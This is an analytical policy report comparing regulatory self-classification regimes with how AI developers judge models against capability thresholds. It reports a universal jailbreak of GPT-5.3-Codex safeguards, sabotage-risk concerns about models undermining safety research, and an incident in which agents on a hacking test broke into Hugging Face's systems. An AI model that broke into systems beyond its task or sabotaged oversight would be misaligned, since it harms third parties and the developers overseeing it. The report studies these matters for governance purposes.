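| Strength of that evidence | Individual cases of too low a class, no rates | Weak | Fairly weak, because good safeguards could also explain it | Moderate that it happens, weak on motive | None yet |

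The GDPR is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same organisations decide both whether to carry out an impact assessment and whether to consult the authority, under the same maximum fine. The small number of consultations and the signs of unnecessary assessments fit the model. Osiej and Czarnecki report from their own practice that Polish managers often avoid consulting because they fear how the authority will react. The need to consult is also harder to judge than the need for an assessment, so delay may not be the only reason for the small number of consultations.

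Export controls have the heaviest sanctions of the four regimes, so over-classification should be most common there. Recent changes have probably pushed exporters in both directions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But one company, the chip-design software maker Cadence, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. The other 52 civil cases averaged about $250,000, so the typical exporter's risk may have grown much less than the total suggests.

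BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023, according to a critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). If each day of waiting costs an exporter $1,000, its tier cost has risen from $38,000 to $62,000, and the expected sanction would have to rise by 63% to keep its cut-off the same. The letter also reports that the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff, which may make discovery less likely.

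Under device law and the AI Act, the stated purpose is often the easiest fact to change. AI providers must establish it before they consider the class, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies learn to design around legal categories, and may split up or rebrand a high-risk system without making it much less harmful. When the Commission proposed to stop registering exempt systems, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection board and supervisor, warned that providers would have an incentive to "unduly claim exemptions".

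The available data can't yet test these forecasts. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used a language model and legal reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups from public descriptions. It put 142 in the high-risk class and couldn't classify 69. Because outsiders made these judgments, they aren't evidence of how the start-ups would classify themselves, but they could serve as a baseline. If far fewer of the same start-ups declare a high-risk system once the rules apply, that would suggest under-classification.

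Honest mistakes under the AI Act may instead lead companies to over-classify. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large company classify their own AI systems. Several considered how someone might misuse a system when the question was about its intended use. That error would tend to raise the system's risk class.

### A case the cost model explains badly

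Blood tests and other diagnostics that examine samples from the body have their own EU regulation, with classes from A to D. A notified body examines devices in both class B and class C, so a maker that wrongly chooses B can't avoid outside review, and the reviewers will probably discover the error. Suppose class C costs €50,000 more than class B, and changing class during the review costs €200,000 in delays. If discovery is certain, the classification cut-off is 0.25, so the model predicts that makers will be cautious, choosing class C once they see a one-in-four chance that it is correct.

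However, DNV, a notified body, reports in *IVDR classification* that it increasingly receives devices classified as B that belong in class C. DNV thinks these errors are rarely intentional and come partly from habits formed under the previous law. The regulation also uses the term "life-threatening" without defining it. In one of DNV's examples, a maker states only that its test measures a particular clotting factor. The maker should also state which patients the test is for, because a wrong result may matter little in a healthy person but be dangerous in someone with a bleeding disorder.

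A maker might still gamble on class B if the notified body would correct the class with little harm to the maker. DNV describes much worse consequences, including long delays, contractual penalties and, for some older products, loss of the right to stay on the market. DNV has an interest in stressing these dangers because it sells certification. It also gives no counts and doesn't mention devices filed in too high a class, so its account can't establish how often either error occurs.

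If DNV is right about the cause, these makers have the wrong estimate of q, the probability that the higher class is correct. A heavier sanction lowers the cut-off but doesn't correct a maker that is confident its device belongs in class B. Exporters make similar mistakes. BIS describes at least a dozen disclosures by universities that had exported chemicals, microorganisms or toxins without authorisation, often because they didn't know the rules for small samples. Mondaq's *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* covers a company that mistakenly labelled 25 controlled lasers EAR99, shipped them to China and later paid $350,000. AI developers could make a similar error if they judge a new model by what the previous one could do.

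### Four predictions for AI developers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. If these companies respond to costs and sanctions as other self-classifying companies seem to, four predictions follow. To test them fairly, a researcher has to estimate what the safeguards cost before looking at how the developer classified the model. Otherwise, the researcher can always explain a high classification by saying the safeguards must have been cheap.

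1. **Developers classify high when the required safeguards are already built and cheap.** Suppose safeguards against biological misuse cost $20 million for the first model and $1 million for each later one, and the expected sanction for a wrongly low class is $10 million. The developer's cut-off falls from 2 to 0.1. On cost alone, it would never choose the higher class for the first model, but would choose it for the next on a slight suspicion. This is when precautionary classification should be common. The prediction fails if developers that already run the safeguards regularly place models below the threshold while admitting that their tests can't rule out the dangerous ability. A series of high classifications wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because later models also tend to be more capable.

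2. **Developers find a model below the threshold when crossing it would delay training or release and the test leaves room for judgment.** Both conditions matter. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer can't easily dispute its own count. It can still stop short of the limit, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that companies modifying a model might do. "Real help" with a weapon is much easier to argue about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that leaves the decision to a Safety Advisory Group without giving the criteria the group will use. Several cases in which a developer postponed a valuable release because of an ambiguous result would refute the prediction. Releases that went ahead after a clearly negative result have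 no bearing on it.

3. **When developers can't avoid a high class, they press for a change in the definition of the threshold or in the safeguards it requires.** Something similar has happened in law. The European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component in July 2026, partly because the old one risked making too many AI systems high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as having a safety function. Companies have to persuade legislators to make such a change, but a developer can amend its own framework. It can also make the safeguards depend on its rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects to one such clause because the risk that the developer accepts then depends on what other companies do. The prediction fails if models clearly cross thresholds and developers leave the definitions and safeguards as they were, or tighten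 them. A single loosening proves little, since the first thresholds were partly guesses. Honest corrections should go in both directions and shouldn't cluster just before a model is due to cross.

4. **Outside testing and public incidents push classifications up.** Both make a wrongly low class more likely to come to light, and an incident can also change what a developer believes about its model. The terms of the testing matter, though. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses confidentiality agreements, and even exit clauses that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. A developer with such a clause has less to fear from a bad result. The prediction fails if developers keep the lower class after outside testers publish contrary findings, or if their classifications of similar models are no higher after a serious incident than before. Outside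 testers can also push a class down. If a developer chose the higher class only because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, better tests may supply the missing evidence.

The two predictions can conflict, for example when a serious incident persuades a developer that discovery is likely just as a rival's launch makes delay more expensive. The model then predicts a higher class only if the expected sanction has risen by a larger proportion than the tier cost. Outsiders may not know enough to tell whether it has, so such cases are poor tests of either prediction.

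### Where the analogy is weak

Plosser and Santos could separate a bank's habits from random error because they had hundreds of loans that several banks had rated. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, each releases a handful a year, and no two developers classify the same model. One unusual chief executive could account for much of any pattern in the classifications. So it will be hard to find more than rough agreement with the predictions, although a few clear contrary cases could still be strong evidence against them.

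Each decision is also more visible because there are few developers. Outsiders are unlikely to notice one misclassified laser, but journalists, rivals and former employees pay attention to a major model. Developers may therefore be more cautious than exporters with the same tier cost. They may also copy one another, and then three similar classifications are hardly better evidence than one.

AI changes faster than the products in the other regimes. A blood test measures the same thing five years after its maker classifies it, but better tools can make an AI model more dangerous within months of release. Its risk class may then be too low, even if the developer classified it honestly and correctly at release. The cost of safeguards can change just as quickly, so a prediction based on last year's cost may fail for reasons unrelated to incentives.

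An exporter can estimate the cost of a mistake from earlier settlements, but a developer has no comparable record for a model that helps someone cause an epidemic. The damage could be far greater than the company could pay, which weakens deterrence just as it does for a small company facing a large fine. But the people who run the company may want to prevent such a disaster regardless of what the disaster would cost the company. The cost model leaves out that motive, so a developer that acts on it will look over-cautious by the cost model's standards.

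The most serious weakness is probably that developers write the thresholds themselves. An exporter didn't choose the control list, but a developer can set a threshold that it doesn't expect to reach for years, and then classify every model correctly. Counting misclassifications wouldn't reveal this. Where no law applies, the expected sanction is also mainly lost trust.

A high risk class can work as advertising, because a developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is unusually capable. Some customers and investors may like that, much as they like a medical claim on a fitness band. If this benefit is large enough, a developer may choose the higher class for reasons that have little to do with caution, even when the safeguards are expensive.

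## How AI developers judge their own models against capability thresholds

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework with capability thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each.

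| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training real help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process through lab equipment without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter to attackers | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
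| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model has reached High in biology.

1. Staff run automated tests on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to its release. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals.
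2. They compare the results with scores chosen in advance, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds. A score above one suggests that the model may have crossed the real threshold.
3. If the picture is unclear, experts examine the model more closely, for example through a study in a working laboratory.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads a report on the results. It can place the model above or below the threshold, or ask for more evidence.
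5. The CEO, or someone the CEO has chosen, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.
6. If the model is High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and against misuse before release. If it is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

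The third step is necessary because a written test can measure only part of what the threshold describes. Even if a model explains perfectly how to rescue a failed experiment, a beginner who follows the explanation may still fail in the lab. Laboratory studies measure the capability more directly but are slow and expensive, so the experts often have to judge from indirect evidence.

OpenAI measures a model's help to beginners against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model might offer only slightly more than the one before it, and none would seem to cross the threshold.

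The CEO has a lot of control over this procedure. Management appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. It also sets the staffing and budget for the work. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

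Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report on all the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the decision. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it also analyzes that model separately.

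Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and adds a lower alert threshold to its tests, which a model should trigger before it reaches the dangerous level. Staff then assess the model further and prepare a response plan for the company's internal councils to review. This gives the company time to build safeguards, unless the next model passes both levels at once.

### Who has to prove what

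When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, its classification depends on whether someone has to show that it is dangerous or that it is not. In the terms of the cost model, this burden of proof is a classification cut-off that the developer announces in advance. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, a rule that requires proof of safety puts the model in the higher class, while a rule that requires proof of danger puts it in the lower one.

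OpenAI does not place the burden of proof on either side, and says the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the advisory group may conclude that it isn't High or Critical and recommend no further action. A low score can therefore be enough to keep a model in the lower class, although OpenAI accepts that any single round of tests gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

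OpenAI describes a stricter practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. The company reports having put models in the higher class when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", a practice known as precautionary classification. But it says it did this "out of an abundance of caution" and doesn't promise to do it every time. In August 2026 it tightened security around an unreleased model for the same reason, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

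An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds before releasing it with standard safeguards. A model near a threshold therefore needed the stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it had crossed the threshold.

Under its current policy, Anthropic considers the threshold for automated AI research to be met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, so a model stays below the threshold until the company reaches that conclusion. For risks above a threshold, however, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Google DeepMind similarly expects a written safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels. Both companies demand proof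 of safety most clearly once someone has decided that the model is dangerous.

### How the frameworks have changed

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds because OpenAI used to score models after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could count as medium risk if its safeguards worked. OpenAI now scores a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately.

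More importantly, OpenAI may now lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm the release and the lack of safeguards, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules and monitoring. In August 2026 it announced another revision, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers the original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

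Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

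For models above the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect model weights well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, record and analyse all critical AI development work, and publish the results. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay a model until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, but without such a lead it makes no firm promise to stop.

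Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. In the cost model, profit lost to an equally good rival counts as a loss to the company but not to society. Anthropic argues that society loses too, because the rival's product is more dangerous. That may be true, but any developer can believe this about its rivals, and one that does has a reason to continue whenever they do. GovAI concludes that being honest about these constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

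Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic doesn't regard the goals as binding but publicly grades itself on them. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met one of the goals in October, ahead of its January 2027 target, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards and comparing the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses.

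On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and so hadn't crossed a threshold for AI research. But it acknowledged that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The current policy has no threshold at that level. It requires either a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain.

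Anthropic raised the research threshold, apparently just before its models would have crossed it, but kept much of the work that crossing the old threshold would have required. The main new duty attached to the old threshold was to write a case about the risks of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had already started doing that voluntarily, and its Risk Reports now cover the subject whether or not a model has crossed the research threshold.

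Anthropic has revised the policy several times since:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress and not to the productivity of researchers. It also stated more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause development when the policy doesn't require it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.
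- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It now asks whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

### What the law adds

Three laws now apply to these decisions or soon will. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them.

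| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same group | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
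| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general | The Commission, through its AI Office |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework describing how they set thresholds and assess their models against them. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause over $1 billion in damage. But the law doesn't specify how capable a model must be to pose such a risk, or how much evidence the developer needs. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the model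 itself. The amended law omits this ban.

The EU's approach is closer to the regimes in earlier sections because legislators chose the first cut-off themselves. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ training operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the higher class. The law thus puts the burden of proof on the developer more plainly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's own framework does.

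This presumption determines only whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply. The developer still has to judge how dangerous the model is and which safeguards it needs. Most leading developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with those duties. Under the code, they define their own risk tiers. The AI Office can ask for their reasoning and run its own evaluation of a model, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

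### The price of a class and the price of a mistake

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much money and time the highest risk class, Critical, can take. The company estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If that work costs $50 million, the monitoring adds roughly $10 million. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. We can't attribute all of this to the Critical class, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems.

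OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop development in the Critical class only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is suitable. The classification would be far more burdensome if OpenAI had to stop development completely. OpenAI first placed a model in that class in September 2026 and judged in the same announcement that the safeguards were sufficient for release, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) records.

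OpenAI expects that developers of later High models can reuse many safeguards, so most releases will need few new ones. This supports the first prediction's assumption that the burden of classifying a model as High falls sharply after the first one.

Outsiders would have trouble discovering a wrong decision. They can test the public version of a model, but it refuses many dangerous requests, and only the developer can give them a version that doesn't. Employees have a better chance of discovering one. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous reports of breaches. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. California also prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. A serious incident could also expose a mistake, but only after the harm has happened.

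Sanctions in the United States are small compared with these costs. In the example behind the first prediction, safeguards cost $20 million for the first model and $1 million for each later one. If the only sanction is a single $1 million fine in California, the developer's cut-off for the first model is 20 even when discovery is certain, so the fine alone would never make it choose the higher class. For a later model, the cut-off is 1 if discovery is certain and 10 if the chance of discovery is 10%. An attorney general might find several violations, but it would take many to change the result for the first model.

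The EU's maximum is much higher. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. At a 10% chance of discovery, the expected sanction is $60 million. The cut-off is then 0.33 for the first model and less than 0.02 for a later one. These figures assume that the Commission treats the wrong decision as a breach and imposes the maximum fine. A developer may worry more about losing customers, staff or the goodwill of legislators than about any of these fines.

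### Does the law reward vague thresholds?

An exporter that misreads the control list has broken the law even if it carefully followed its own procedures. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer mainly has to follow the framework it wrote. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 63% on a virology test, and both release it without extra safeguards. The first developer's published framework puts any model that scores above 60% in the higher risk class, while the second's promises to consider all the evidence. Both have taken the same risk, but only the first has clearly broken its framework. The attorney general also could not penalize a third developer that had set its threshold at 90%.

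A developer's lawyers can reduce the expected sanction at no cost by replacing numbers with words like "holistic", or by promising only what the company is sure to do anyway. Better enforcement strengthens this incentive because it makes a precise promise more likely to lead to a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal duties from their voluntary policies. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the EU's code. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic also covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. This separation lets a company keep its ambitious promises in a different document from its enforceable ones.

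OpenAI's two documents only partly fit that suspicion. The legal one has nothing like the voluntary framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model. But its middle tier for biological weapons uses nearly the same wording as the framework's High threshold, and it covers harmful manipulation, which the framework doesn't. It also applies to much smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths, while the framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The companies may have separated the documents because the laws define risk differently. Anthropic gives competition, not legal liability, as its reason for weakening its commitments in February.

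The main reply to the objection is that publication lets outsiders hold a company to what it wrote. Before SB 53, a developer could have no framework or keep it secret. Now a large developer must publish one, and if it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics can then point out weak commitments. For example, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed its clearer structure but objected that it hardly mentions how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this ban might apply to voluntary frameworks too.

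Publishing a framework probably works better against lax thresholds than against vague ones. Outsiders can see that one company set its threshold at 90% and a rival set its at 60%, and can ask why. If a company has promised only to use its judgment, they can complain that the promise is empty, but they can't show that the company broke it. They also can't tell from a published framework whether the developer applied it correctly to a particular model, since that depends on test results the developer may redact.

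A vague framework protects developers less in Europe, where the Commission can evaluate a model and decide that the developer's assessment was inadequate, even if the developer followed its own framework exactly. But the Commission has been able to impose fines for only a few months, so developers have little experience to help them estimate how often it will check.

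## Developers' threshold decisions compared with the predictions

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made several threshold decisions that can test the four predictions about AI developers. The most informative are those where the developer's tests were inconclusive, because a model that clearly can or can't do something dangerous should get the same class however burdensome that class is for the developer.

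### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without proof of need

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic designed them to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards, and said it might remove them if later tests put the model below the threshold. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company's chief scientist said Opus 4 did better than earlier models in internal tests of advising beginners on biological weapons.

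The safeguards imposed some burdens on Anthropic and its users. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It also added filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. These filters need moderate extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But Anthropic had expected when it released its previous model that it might soon need ASL-3, and it had the safeguards ready in time.

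Choosing the lower class might even have delayed the release, because Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. For example, if the safeguards were ready, the studies that could settle the question would take another 60 days, and each day of waiting cost $1 million, then accepting the higher class would save $60 million.

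On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet by narrowing the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. Its announcement of the safeguards lists protection against more sophisticated insider threats among the areas it still had to improve. The timing could be innocent, because staff compare their security with the written standard most carefully just before they have to declare that they meet it. They may then find requirements that were unrealistic from the start, but the company has little reason at that point to look for requirements that were too weak.

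Obsolete criticises a different change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning. In May 2025 its policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. If so, Anthropic dropped the promise seven months before Opus 4, which makes the timing less suspicious than that of the security change.

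### GPT-5.3-Codex: one doubt resolved upwards, another downwards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats it as High in cybersecurity, its first model in that class. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model belonged there, but couldn't rule it out.

The model had passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had kept the predecessor below High because it wasn't consistent enough, but on the consistency test the new model scored 90% and the old one 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. OpenAI also considers good results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, so it could have defended classifying the new model below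 High.

Outside testing didn't force OpenAI's decision either. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. In Irregular's shorter challenges, the model was clearly better than its predecessor at attacking simulated networks, but about as good at finding software flaws and avoiding detection.

By then, OpenAI could classify a model as High with fairly little disruption. Before the release, it wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was already planning as though each new model could reach High. It modelled its monitoring system on the one it used for biology. Customers who logged in kept access to the model's hacking abilities by default, although those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only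 about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer many different forbidden requests. OpenAI relied partly on detecting and banning people who used such tricks.

A dispute followed over what the class required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework demands against a High model acting on its own, for example by sabotaging safety research. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, sets out the two readings:

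- The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity.
- OpenAI says it requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI accepts that the wording is ambiguous and says it will make the meaning clearer.

Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

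If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI chose the correct class but didn't do all the work that class required. But OpenAI's reading also requires a second classification, of whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI decided that it didn't, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts. OpenAI admits it has no robust tests for this ability, and the Midas Project objects that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

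OpenAI was therefore unsure about the same model's hacking ability and its autonomy. It chose the higher risk classification for hacking, where it had most of the safeguards, and the lower one for autonomy, where it didn't. OpenAI says its internal monitoring, which could review the model's activity but not stop it in time, would not have been adequate against the risks from autonomy. A generally cautious or careless attitude can't explain the difference, since the same company made both decisions for the same release. However, the evidence also differed. The model had passed every warning test for hacking, while OpenAI says the indirect tests didn't show long-range autonomy.

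### Claude Opus 4.6: the lower class, with the report anyway

In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for AI research, while admitting that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had crossed it. Anthropic nevertheless published a sabotage risk report, which examines the danger that the model might undermine Anthropic's work.

This decision is surprising if only the expense of the safeguards is considered, because Anthropic was already doing the main extra work that the higher class required. Under the rule it had applied to Opus 4, its doubt might have been enough to justify that class. Anthropic may have believed that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It may also have wanted to avoid the publicity of announcing that a model could. The label probably made little difference to safety, because Anthropic wrote the report anyway.

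### GPT-5.6: High in two categories out of three

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* for three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The company treated all three as High in cybersecurity and biology, including Luna, the smallest and cheapest. None reached High in AI self-improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. OpenAI kept the models below Critical because they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without human help. Irregular also found that Sol was still limited against such targets.

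OpenAI first gave the models only to a small group of partners. It said the US government had asked for this limited preview, so the delay didn't result from the models' risk class and is weak evidence of the burden a risk class places on a developer.

### GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical model

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, is the strongest evidence against the view that developers avoid burdensome risk classes. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of tests that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and announced this the next day. OpenAI reported at the time that it had also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September.

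OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a version of the test with newer ones. Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts discovered that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

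These results are strong, but OpenAI could still have argued for the lower class. A model can reach Critical by attacking "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and it is unclear whether two systems count as many. It can also reach Critical by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical class could have cited that last finding.

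The rating affected customers. By default, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to write sample attacks, which security staff use to check whether a flaw is serious, but it completed 92% for organisations in a trusted programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first offered the model to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

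### What the Critical rating cost OpenAI

The burden of the rating is difficult to separate from that of an incident shortly before it. Agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved. The two-week training pause was a response to the incident, and OpenAI would presumably have improved its security even if Astra had been less capable.

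Only the cost that the rating adds should count as its tier cost. OpenAI identifies one such item: after 7 August, it monitored all of Astra's work with software tools, not just training and tests. In a hypothetical example, the new safeguards cost $200 million, but the company would have spent $150 million of that after the incident anyway. The rating therefore adds only $50 million, and with an expected sanction of $100 million, the company's cut-off is 0.5 instead of 2. It will then accept the Critical class if it thinks the class is more likely right than wrong.

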